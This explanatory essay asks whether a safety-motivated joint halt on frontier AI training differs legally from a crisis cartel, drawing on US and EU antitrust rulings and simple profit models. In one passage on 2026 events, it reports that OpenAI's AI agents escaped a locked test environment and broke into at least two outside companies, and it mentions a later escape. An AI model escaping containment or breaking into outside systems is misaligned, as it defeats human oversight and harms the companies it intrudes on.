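# Does a Safety-Motivated Halt on Frontier AI Training Differ in Law from a Crisis Cartel?

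## What is a crisis cartel, and what would a joint halt on frontier training involve?

A crisis cartel is an agreement among competitors to cut capacity or output, or to keep prices up, in response to a crisis in their industry. Its members usually argue that without the agreement, firms will fail, workers will lose their jobs and the industry will shrink in a disorderly way. Competition authorities usually still condemn it, because customers pay higher prices to support the firms.

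In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to talk publicly about jointly slowing the development of their most capable models to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A binding deal to do this would also be an agreement among competitors to do less than competition would push them to. The legal question is whether the safety motive, or anything else about such a deal, distinguishes it from a crisis cartel.

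An invented example shows how a crisis cartel works. Ten identical plants can each make 100 tonnes a week. Running a plant costs €60 a tonne. Loan payments and upkeep add the equivalent of €40 a tonne at full output, and the owner owes them whether or not the plant runs. While customers buy 1,000 tonnes at €100, everyone breaks even. Then demand drops, and customers want only 700 tonnes at that price. Each owner would still rather sell at €70 than stand idle, since €70 covers the running cost and pays something towards the loans. So all ten keep producing, the price falls towards €60, and they all lose money. Closing three plants would bring the price back to €100, but no owner wants to close for the benefit of the other nine. In a crisis cartel, the owners decide jointly who closes, and the survivors may compensate those who leave. Customers who were paying €70 go back to paying €100. Competition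 would eventually have removed the spare capacity too, by bankrupting the weakest owners, but the owners would not have chosen which plants closed or when.

### Frontier training, and the trouble with stopping alone

Frontier training is the computing-intensive process of making AI models that match or exceed the most capable yet made. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal settings until it predicts a huge body of text and other data well. Later stages shape the model's behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. The developer then sells access to the finished model, rather than the training itself, through subscriptions or fees charged to businesses that build on it.

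A developer that fears its next model could simply not train it, but its competitors might continue. In June, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, conceded in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and would accomplish little else. If the least cautious developers catch up in the meantime, everyone may end up less safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains in game-theory terms that all may be better off if all slow down, yet any company or country that slows alone risks losing commercially and strategically. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on large training runs and collected tens of thousands of signatures. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*,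 no developer paused because none could be confident that the rest would follow.

The ten plant owners face a similar predicament, which is one reason to take the comparison with crisis cartels seriously. But the losses fall on different people. When the plants overproduce, the owners lose money and their customers enjoy low prices, whereas the feared harm from a race between AI developers falls largely on people who neither make models nor buy them. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it.

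### What the companies proposed in 2026

The June essay came from the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company that studies AI's effects on society. It discussed recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May its own model was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and the length of task that AI systems could reliably finish was doubling about every four months. At the end of the essay, Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same.

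A joint halt would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Someone would have to decide in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret could take the lead.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A week later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the full text, which is more modest than some of the headlines about it. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down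 unilaterally, and that the tools to pace the whole frontier do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, remarked that a coordinated slowdown would bring antitrust problems.

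On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support.

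His rivals answered the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026), and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied, "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed in public (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Within a week, paying subscribers had sued all four companies, alleging that this exchange was an illegal agreement, and President Trump had rejected the whole idea.

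The only concrete slowdown to come out of the autumn's essays was one that Anthropic decided on alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its stored parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, and that its existing models stayed available throughout. OpenAI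 had also decided on its own to stop training after the July breach and, Fortune reported, again in September after another escape.

So none of the companies has proposed an outright joint halt. The June offer comes closest, and it fits poorly with what Anthropic's chief executive wrote in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks instead for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But the companies have been discussing limits on a rival's progress as well as their own, and a halt is the simplest such limit.

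### The basic rules in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on agreements between companies, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A restraint is a limit an agreement places on how its parties compete. Almost any business contract restrains someone, so courts have long read the statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

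A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. Anthropic's six-week delay involved none, so it falls outside Section 1 even if customers wanted the next model sooner. An agreement does not have to be signed or even explicit, and a plaintiff can prove one with circumstantial evidence. But similar conduct by rivals is not enough if each had its own reasons for it.

Once a plaintiff has shown an agreement, the court must decide which legal category it belongs to. This step, called characterization, determines how closely the court examines the agreement, and it often settles the case. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of harm, and the court does not consider justifications for them. Price-fixing among competitors is the standard example, and limits on output are another. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme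 Court said that courts ordinarily condemn both because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. But the Court made an exception for the football agreement, examining it in more detail because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some limits, and still ruled against the association.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm, such as higher prices or lower quality. The defendant may then point to a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the parties could have achieved it by less restrictive means. Other public benefits may not count at all, so even a defendant who escapes the per se rule cannot assume that a court will consider a safety argument.

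One established way for competitors to avoid the per se category is to show that their agreement is an ancillary restraint, meaning a limit on competition that is needed to carry out a wider lawful arrangement. For example, two firms that build a factory together may agree not to hire away each other's engineers during the project. A limit with no such arrangement behind it is "naked", and in Felstead's view a formal agreement to pause training risks that label. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses from an unlawful agreement, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities choose not to.

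This uncertainty predates the events of 2026. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to spell out what safety coordination antitrust law allows. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter collaboration that would turn out to be lawful.

### The basic rules in the European Union

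The European rules also apply to American developers if their agreement affects competition in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to prevent, restrict or distort competition. It also covers looser coordination, which the treaty calls concerted practices. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A halt on training fits those words better than it fits the American phrase "output limitation". The examples only illustrate the prohibition, so an authority would still have to establish an anticompetitive object or effect.

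A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that the authority need not prove its actual effects. To decide whether an agreement qualifies, the European courts look at its terms, its objective aims, and its legal and economic context. If it does not qualify, the authority has to show harmful effects by comparing the actual market with the market as it would have been without the agreement.

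European law then has a second stage that the American per se rule lacks. The Article 101(3) exemption permits a restrictive agreement if it meets four conditions:

- it helps to improve the production or distribution of goods, or to promote technical or economic progress;
- it gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit;
- it imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims;
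- it does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The parties must prove all four conditions. Even a restriction by object can meet them in principle, so European law, unlike the per se rule, always allows the parties to argue a justification. In practice, very few such restrictions qualify. An agreement that doesn't meet the conditions is void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

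### The example halt

The legal arguments are easier to test on a definite agreement than on "pacing" in general. The example halt is hypothetical, and no company has proposed it in these terms:

- Four developers, which together earn 90% of the revenue from paid access to frontier models, sign an agreement whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk.
- For six months, none of them will start a training run above a stated amount of computing.
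- Their existing models stay on sale.
- An independent auditor checks that all four comply.
- Nobody receives payment for stopping.

The agreement still allows a good deal of competition. Each developer sets its own prices, improves its existing products and does as much safety research as it likes. Each may also start smaller training runs and finish a large one already under way. Developers outside the agreement, including those abroad, may train whatever they want. But the four parties together hold nearly the whole market, so they cannot argue that their agreement is too small to matter.

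*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) outlined an earlier scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, which pause related work as well. They all resume once adequate precautions are in place and defined safety thresholds are met. The scheme has four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, pauses under a formal agreement, pauses overseen by a shared auditor, and pauses required by law. The example halt takes its formal agreement and shared auditor from this scheme, but it begins on a fixed date, whether or not any model has failed a test. This makes the halt harder to defend, but also easier to analyse because the quality of the test is not in dispute.

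The features that would make a halt work also make it legally weak. A halt that nobody commits to or checks would probably collapse, for the reasons Anthropic gave in June. But a plaintiff would use the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for defection to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Felstead calls this the real quagmire. In the example halt, the developers signed a document, so there would be hardly any dispute about whether they agreed, and the argument would turn almost at once to how to characterize the agreement.

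Defenders of the halt can point to three differences from a crisis cartel. The developers want to protect outsiders from an externality, whereas a cartel's members want to rescue themselves. The halt stops training, which is an input, and takes no existing product off the market, while a cartel typically cuts what customers can buy. The halt also ends after six months, but a plant closed under a crisis cartel may never reopen.

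The obvious objection is that a court should classify an agreement by its content, not its motive. On this view, what matters is that four competitors have promised one another not to do something that competition would otherwise have driven them to do. Motives are easy to profess and hard to verify, and members of crisis cartels have usually had respectable ones. Rulings on Irish beef processors and American oil companies also support the objection. But it mostly weakens the claim about aim. The halt also stops training instead of sales, and it lasts six months. Those are facts about what the developers agreed to do, so a court that ignored their motives entirely would still have to decide what to make of both.

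## Why did the Irish beef and Socony oil rulings set the parties' reasons aside?

The objection that courts classify an agreement by its content, whatever the motive, rests largely on two rulings. American oil companies in the 1930s and Irish beef processors in the 2000s each defended an agreement as the remedy for a real crisis in their industry. The judges gave the crisis no weight when they classified the agreement, so they did not need to doubt that it was real. But purpose still mattered in both cases. The oil companies meant to raise prices, and the processors had designed their terms to make competitors leave the market. A good cause therefore won't change how courts classify a safety halt, but the halt doesn't necessarily belong in the same category as either agreement.

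### How the oil companies held up the price of gasoline

In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the convictions of major oil companies and individuals under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The case arose after producers, above all in the East Texas field discovered in 1930, pumped so much crude oil that its price once fell to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Texas limited production, but many producers ignored the limits, and gasoline made from their illegal "hot oil" sold for less than other gasoline. Small independent refiners had little storage and feared losing their suppliers and regular customers if they shut down, so they sold their surplus, known in the trade as "distress" gasoline, for whatever price they could get.

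The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a New Deal statute, let federal officials approve some industry agreements. They approved several programmes for buying up the surplus, but these had little success. In early 1935 the major companies organised their own. Their committee estimated that about 17 independent refiners in the Mid-Continent oil field would produce 600 to 700 railway tank cars of distress gasoline a month. Each major company chose one or more of these refiners as its "dancing partner" and bought the surplus at the going market price. Nobody signed a contract, and the record contained no evidence of a penalty for dropping out. The programme ran for more than a year, alongside a similar one in East Texas.

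By buying the independents' fairly small surplus at the market price, the major companies could raise the price of nearly all the gasoline in the Midwest. The independents sold on the spot market, where buyers and sellers bargain over single loads for delivery within a week or two. According to the indictment, these sales made up less than 5% of the gasoline sold in the region. But the major companies sold about 83% of the region's gasoline, and most of their contracts with wholesalers tied the price to the spot price. Retail prices tended to follow the spot price too. The average service station price, before tax, rose from 12.56 cents a gallon in early March 1935 to 13.83 cents by mid-June. Tighter control of hot oil and growing demand also helped raise prices, but for the Court it was enough that the buying contributed.

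### Why the Supreme Court would not weigh their reasons

The companies wanted to show that they had only removed a "competitive evil". They said distress sales had pushed prices below the cost of production, and the programme let prices return to a normal competitive level while keeping small refiners in business. They also offered evidence that federal officials had known about the programme and acquiesced, but the Court said this gave them no immunity without the formal approval that Congress required.

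The oil case also had a conservation argument in its background. When crude oil sells for less than it costs to pump, owners abandon their low-yield wells, and changes underground can make those wells hard to reopen. Such wells held about 40% of the country's known reserves. This argument comes closer to a safety argument than the usual complaint about ruinous competition does, because the whole country would have borne the loss. The Court described it but gave it no weight in deciding whether the agreement was lawful.

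The court of appeals had sided with the companies, holding that the agreement was illegal only if it restrained trade unreasonably, so the jury should have considered the agreement's character and its effect on competition. Justice Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, disagreed. He wrote that defendants in price-fixing cases had always complained of ruinous competition and financial disaster. If courts accepted this as a defence, they would have to decide in every case whether the price was reasonable, and a reasonable price could become unreasonable when conditions changed, with nobody supervising it. He added that the choice belonged to Congress, which had allowed neither competitive abuses nor good intentions as a defence. Price-fixing agreements that Congress had not approved "are not evaluated in terms of their purpose, aim, or effect" in removing competitive evils.

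Some of these reasons apply better than others to a safety halt. A court might not have to decide whether a price was reasonable, but it would have to decide whether six months' delay reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to justify the loss of competition, which is hardly easier. The point about Congress applies better. If judges may not trade competition for a more orderly oil industry, they need to explain why they may trade it for safety.

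Still, *Socony* is narrower than its reputation, because it sets "one uniform rule applicable to all industries alike" only "so far as price-fixing agreements are concerned". AI developers cannot claim that their unusual industry deserves an exception, but a plaintiff must first show either that the halt is a price-fixing agreement or that the per se rule applies on another basis.

The Court also referred to purpose in its rule against combinations formed "for the purpose and with the effect of" raising, lowering or stabilising a price. The judges found ample evidence of that purpose, including a company memorandum about expected further rises in the wholesale price and, as a result, in the price at the pump. They distinguished an earlier case, about a Chicago grain exchange that restricted its members' bids after trading hours, partly because nobody had tried to show that the restriction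 was meant to move prices. They also said that the fault lay in timing and placing the purchases to keep a floor under the market, not merely in removing a surplus.

*Socony* is still a risky precedent for developers. The Court defined price-fixing broadly and said that the means used to fix prices didn't matter. In a footnote it added that the agreement itself is the offence, so prosecutors need not normally prove that prices rose or that the conspirators had the power to raise them. In this case they had to prove a rise only to establish the Wisconsin court's jurisdiction. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the halt was an indirect way to hold up subscription prices, and an internal message welcoming a break from price cuts would be valuable evidence. Without such evidence, the stronger argument against the halt under American law is that it limits output, which *Socony* doesn't settle.

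### What the beef processors agreed to do

The Irish ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), usually called *BIDS* after the company the beef processors formed. Verica Trstenjak, an Advocate General, advised the court in a non-binding opinion before it ruled. Trstenjak (2008), in *The Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd*, attributed the industry's excess capacity to heavy support for building plants regardless of demand for beef, and to seasonal peaks in supply that later flattened out. Even at the remaining peaks, processing capacity exceeded the volume of cattle by about 32%.

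In 1998 a study for the Irish government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with those that stayed compensating those that left. A task force set up by the agriculture minister reached similar conclusions the next year. In 2002 the ten principal processors, which supplied about 93% of the market, formed BIDS to carry out a version of the plan. They meant to remove about 25% of capacity, enough to process 420,000 cattle a year.

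The companies that left (the "goers") would decommission their plants. They could sell the equipment only outside the island of Ireland, or to the remaining companies as back-ups and spare parts. They would keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete in Irish beef processing for two years. The companies that remained (the "stayers") would fund the goers' compensation through a levy of €2 a head on their usual volume of cattle and €11 on every animal above it.

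The two rates mattered because they penalised growth. Suppose two stayers want the same animal, and only one of them has already reached its usual volume. That company would pay €11 if it bought the animal, while its rival would pay €2. It has a €9 disadvantage because it has been busier, perhaps because it is better run.

The processors acted openly and sent the standard contract to the Irish Competition Authority themselves, which went to court to stop them. In 2006 Ireland's High Court ruled for the processors, finding that the remaining plants could handle all the cattle and that prices were unlikely to rise. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether such an agreement was a restriction by object.

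### Why reasons had to wait for the exemption

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Irish beef processors' agreement had the object of restricting competition. The processors had argued that they wanted to make the industry more competitive, not to harm consumers. In paragraph 21, the Court replied that even if the parties had not intended to restrict competition and wanted only to remedy a crisis, their intentions were "irrelevant" to the prohibition in what is now Article 101(1). An agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also pursues a legitimate objective. The processors could raise their reasons only under the exemption in what is now Article 101(3).

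The judges then worked out the object of the arrangements from their terms and setting. In paragraphs 31 to 33, they found that the arrangements would change the market's structure by encouraging competitors to withdraw. The aim was to make companies that together held more than 90% of the market more profitable by bringing them closer to the size at which costs per animal are lowest. To do this, the plan would leave far fewer processors and eliminate almost 75% of the excess capacity.

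Paragraph 34 adds a broader principle that each company must decide its own policy on the market and may not deliberately replace the risks of competition with cooperation. According to paragraph 35, the agreement let the processors share the cost of improving their profits, which they could otherwise have done only by competing harder or merging. Paragraphs 36 to 38 address particular clauses. The €11 levy discouraged the remaining processors from growing, and the limits on selling and reusing plants discouraged newcomers, because taking over an old plant costs much less than building one.

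The processors' best argument was that total output would not fall, because those that stayed in the industry could meet all the demand. Trstenjak answered this more fully than the judges did. Spare capacity is a source of competition, as in the hypothetical example of the ten plants. If one of only two suppliers agreed to stop while the other could serve everybody, she reasoned, output might stay the same but competition would largely disappear. She called the Irish plan the "buying off" of competition.

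The treaty's two-stage test is another ground for disregarding the parties' reasons under Article 101(1), because the parties bear the burden of proof only at the second stage. If a good reason could take a restrictive agreement outside Article 101(1), the parties would never have to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefit or that the restriction was indispensable. Trstenjak gave the example of lower production costs, which benefit producers first and benefit consumers only if some of the saving reaches them.

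The courts never finally decided whether the processors met the four conditions for an exemption. According to the CCPC's *Beef Industry Development Society Investigation* (2011), the Irish regulator's history of the case, the Irish Supreme Court held in 2009 that the agreement infringed European law and sent the question of an exemption back to the High Court. The European Commission submitted observations in 2010, but BIDS withdrew its claim in January 2011, before the High Court could rule, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the competition authority's costs. The only indication of how the claim might have fared is from 2006, when the High Court ruled for the processors on Article 101(1) but said they had not shown that consumers would get a fair share of the benefits.

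### Three things that people call motive

Much of the confusion about these rulings comes from using one word for three different things:

- **Private intention** is what the people who made the agreement wanted for themselves or their companies.
- **The further end** is the benefit that the agreement is supposed to bring about, such as a stable industry or a lower risk of catastrophe.
- **The objective aim** is what the terms are designed to do to competition, whoever signed them and whatever they hoped for.

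In the example halt, the parties' private intentions might range from sincere fear to relief at a break from an expensive race. Their further goal is to reduce catastrophic risk. The halt's objective aim, on the most literal reading, is to stop four rivals from starting large training runs for six months.

In *Socony*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that good private intentions and a worthy further aim, such as helping the industry, are no defence to price-fixing. Evidence of an intention to affect prices can still help to convict, and the companies' wish to raise prices was part of the case against them.

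In *BIDS*, the Court of Justice of the European Union likewise held that neither innocent intentions nor the wish to end a crisis could prevent a finding that the agreement had a restrictive object. It left the parties' further purpose to be considered under Article 101(3). Most of the court's reasoning concerned the agreement's objective aim.

Trstenjak gave intentions somewhat more weight. She began with the necessary consequences of an agreement, and said that parties cannot normally escape them by claiming to have wanted something else. But she accepted that a court may also take intentions into account, and that the history of how the agreement came about may reveal them. This could help or hurt a developer, since the drafts and messages behind a halt might show real fear of an accident or a wish to hold back a faster rival.

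She was stricter about context, which she said mattered under Article 101(1) only where it cast doubt on whether competition was being restricted. It was not a "gateway for any factor" in the agreement's favour. She gave three situations where context could raise that doubt. First, there may be no real competition to restrict. Second, an agreement may restrict the parties but promote competition overall, perhaps by helping a newcomer enter the market. Third, the restriction may be ancillary to a wider arrangement that promotes competition or is neutral towards it.

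The example halt fits none of these well. The four developers compete intensely, and the halt brings in no new competitor. The limit on training is the whole agreement, so it is not ancillary to anything. Developers might have a stronger case if the pause supported a joint testing programme that could not work while new runs were under way, but they would have to show that the programme was lawful in itself and needed the pause. Trstenjak's examples of ancillary restrictions include rules on professional ethics and on doping in sport, but the Court of Justice does not apply that line of cases to restrictions by object.

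### How later judgments narrowed the category

*BIDS* left authorities a good deal of room to call an agreement restrictive by object. The Court of Justice of the European Union reduced that room in *Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v European Commission* (2014), or *Cartes Bancaires*. French banks had formed a group so that each bank's cards would work at the others' cash machines and with the merchants they had signed up. The system needed banks both to issue cards and to recruit merchants. In 2002 the group told the Commission that it planned new fees, including one for banks whose card issuing far outweighed their merchant recruiting. The group said these banks were free-riding on the efforts of the others, but the Commission thought the fees were meant to hold back newcomers.

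The General Court, the EU's lower court, agreed with the Commission. It compared the fees with the Irish arrangements because a bank had to pay or limit the number of cards it issued. The Court of Justice of the European Union set that ruling aside. An agreement is restrictive by object only if it reveals by its nature "a sufficient degree of harm", and being capable of restricting competition is not enough. Otherwise, the Commission would not have to prove the effects of agreements that nobody had shown to be inherently harmful.

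The judges also distinguished the Irish arrangements from the banks' fees, because the processors' own wording showed that they wanted competitors to withdraw in order to concentrate the market and remove excess capacity. The banks meant their fees to balance two activities that depended on each other. The fees might still shut out newcomers, but that was a question about their effects.

The banks won at first because the context changed the best description of what the fees were for, not because their purpose was legitimate. The Court repeated that an agreement against free-riding can have a restrictive object. *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)* (Canapa, 2016) reports that the General Court later found that the same fees restricted competition by effect.

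The Court has continued to examine context since then, but has not always sided with the parties. In 2025 it upheld a by-object finding against the drug companies Teva and Cephalon over a patent settlement. Mondaq's *Pay for delay continued* notes that the Commission and the General Court had considered the companies' explanations and found none strong enough to displace the finding.

The most recent guidance is in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026). In April 2020, with the football season suspended, Portuguese clubs agreed not to hire players who ended their contracts because of the pandemic. The Court said that judges assessing an agreement's purpose must determine its objective aims "from a competition standpoint". Legitimate objectives and the absence of an intention to restrict competition are "not decisive", which is slightly softer than the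 "irrelevant" of 2008. The pandemic did not justify an exception to Article 101(1), but the national court had to take its effect on the sector into account.

The clubs could make the unusual argument that matches would be less fair if rich clubs could pick up their rivals' players before the season resumed. The agreement restricted competition for players but could also protect competition on the pitch. The Court accepted that this might keep the agreement out of the by-object category, and left the decision to the Portuguese court. The Court distinguished such a case from one in which the parties combine an anticompetitive aim with others that are legitimate "but neutral from a competition standpoint". Competition Bulletin (2026) likewise interprets the judgment as giving some sporting agreements a limited way out.

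That distinction is bad for a safety halt. Reducing the risk of catastrophe is a legitimate aim, and perhaps a far more important one than a fair football season, but it doesn't concern competition. Developers would do better to argue that their terms are not harmful enough by nature to count as a restriction by object. That argument is harder to make if the halt counts as a limit on production capacity, because the Court lists cartels that limit capacity among the most harmful forms of collusion, and an authority can keep its examination of their context brief.

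### The Irish plan and the example halt compared

| Feature | BIDS | Example halt |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Ten processors with about 93% of supply | Four developers with 90% of revenue from paid access to frontier models |
| Stated reason | Overcapacity of about 32% and the losses expected from it | Catastrophic risk, largely to outsiders |
| What the parties cut | About 25% of processing capacity | New training runs above a stated amount of computing |
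| Who stops | Some companies leave and the rest carry on | All four stop starting large runs |
| Permanent exit | Yes, with plants decommissioned | No, all four may resume |
| Payments to leave | Yes, funded by the stayers | None |
| Penalty for growth | €11 a head above usual volume, against €2 below it | None on sales, but no large new runs |
| Barriers to newcomers | Limits on selling plants and reusing land | None, and outsiders may train freely |
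| Plan to restore profits | Yes, through fewer companies and fuller plants | None in the terms |
| Control of prices | None, stayers set their own | None, each developer sets its own |
| Duration | Two years for the non-compete clause, five for the land | Six months |

Unlike the Irish plan, the halt has no payments to leave, permanent exit or plan to restore profits. The Court relied on the withdrawal of competitors and the recovery of profits when it identified the object of the Irish arrangements in 2008, and cited them again in 2014 to explain why the bank fees were different. An authority would therefore need more than *BIDS* to condemn the halt by object. The similar market shares and the freedom to set prices do little to distinguish the two agreements. Nor does the halt's shorter duration at this stage, because the Court held that time limits did not alter the Irish plan's restrictive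 object.

The halt is more restrictive in one respect, though. The Irish stayers could still produce more and add capacity, even if the levy made growth expensive. Under the halt, none of the four developers may start a large run, even if it is willing to pay. BIDS argued in its defence that its arrangements did not freeze capacity or involve exchanging information. The halt is a freeze, and its auditor must collect information from all four developers. Trstenjak also wrote that Article 101(1) protects competition as a source of both innovative products and low prices for consumers. New frontier models are presumably innovative products.

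The principle that companies must decide their policies independently also counts against the halt, since the developers would plainly be replacing the risks of a race with cooperation. But that cannot be enough on its own to show a restriction by object, or the French banks would have lost that argument too. Under *BIDS*, the developers could not use their safety motive as an answer under Article 101(1), but the competition authority would still have to show that this particular freeze is harmful enough by its nature.

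Developers should rely less on the absence of a plan to restore profits than on the other two missing features. Anyone can check the document for payments and permanent exits. But four companies that all postpone an expensive training run may become more profitable without a written plan to do so, and a plaintiff would look for signs that they expected this.

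## Would a halt raise the developers' profits, as a crisis cartel does?

Defenders of a halt say it responds to a danger to outsiders, whereas a crisis cartel responds to its members' own losses. That distinction depends partly on the developers' finances, so it could be wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic are losing billions of dollars a quarter, and a halt would suspend some of their most expensive work. If a joint halt would raise profits even if AI posed no danger, profit would be enough to explain why the developers agreed to it.

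### How a crisis cartel makes money

If the price in the ten-plant example falls to €60 a tonne, sales cover only the running costs. Each owner loses the €4,000 a week it owes for loans and upkeep, and the industry loses €40,000. If three plants close and the price returns to €100, the other seven break even. The industry still loses €12,000 a week on the closed plants, but that is €28,000 less than before. The €28,000 comes from customers, who now pay €40 more for each of the 700 tonnes they buy. They also go without 300 tonnes that they would have bought at the lower price.

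If the owners instead kept all ten plants open and ran each at 70 tonnes, loans and upkeep would add about €57 to the cost of a tonne, compared with €40 in a full plant. Fuller plants have lower unit costs, and the industry saves money if closing a plant also ends its upkeep. The Irish beef processors hoped to restore their profits in this way.

### How a halt could pay

The most direct saving would be on training. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those figures cover all its computing, so a halt on large training runs would save only part of the money. Anthropic might also still owe much of it during a halt. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*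 (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. If those contracts are firm, the money would be owed regardless, like the plant owners' loans. But a developer could use the idle chips to serve more customers, which would be profitable while demand for computing exceeds supply.

A halt could also keep current models on sale for longer. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train. If its developer replaces it after nine months, the training costs $333 million for each month of sales. If the model stays on sale for 15 months, the figure falls to $200 million. This is the closest parallel to the fuller plants in a crisis cartel, because the developer spreads a fixed cost over more sales.

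A halt might also slow the fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance may fall between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. At a 10-fold rate, a task that costs $1 in January would cost about 32 cents in July. If a halt kept the price at 50 cents, customers would pay over 50% more. The rate varies a lot with the task, though, and another estimate, for one mathematics test, is only about 3-fold a year.

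A halt would leave several causes of falling prices in place. Developers could still train smaller, cheaper models and run their existing ones more efficiently, and each would still set its own prices. A developer that cannot win customers with a better model may cut prices more aggressively.

The last possible gain is protection from challengers. Whichever developer had the best model when the halt began would probably keep its lead over the other three for longer. But the example halt doesn't protect the four from outsiders, who may train freely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. Six months without new large runs could use up much of the developers' lead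 over open models, and selling existing models for longer is worth little if customers can get something similar almost free.

A halt that covered every developer would protect the leading developers better than a partial halt would. It would also be safer, so wanting wide coverage is not evidence of either a profit motive or a safety motive.

The developers would have to weigh these gains against the lost revenue from better models. How much they would lose depends on where that revenue comes from. If new models mostly take customers from rivals, a joint halt would save the developers the billions they spend competing for the same customers. If new models mostly attract new customers and new uses, all the developers would lose sales.

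### Two developers and two reasons to stop

In a small example, two developers each decide whether to train a new model. If both train, each earns 2. If only one trains, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. The example has two versions, which differ in what each developer earns if neither trains.

| What the developers do | Profits when a joint halt pays | Profits when a joint halt costs money | The same, after subtracting the harm |
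|---|---|---|---|
| Both train | 2 each | 2 each | 0 each |
| Only one trains | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 4 and −1 |
| Neither trains | 3 each | 1 each | 1 each |

If a joint halt earns each of two developers 3, profit alone explains why they would agree to it. When its rival trains, a developer earns 2 by training and 0 by stopping. When its rival stops, it earns 5 by training and 3 by stopping. Training is more profitable either way, so without an agreement both train and earn 2. An enforceable agreement to halt raises each developer's profit from 2 to 3, just as an agreement to close plants raises the plant owners' profits.

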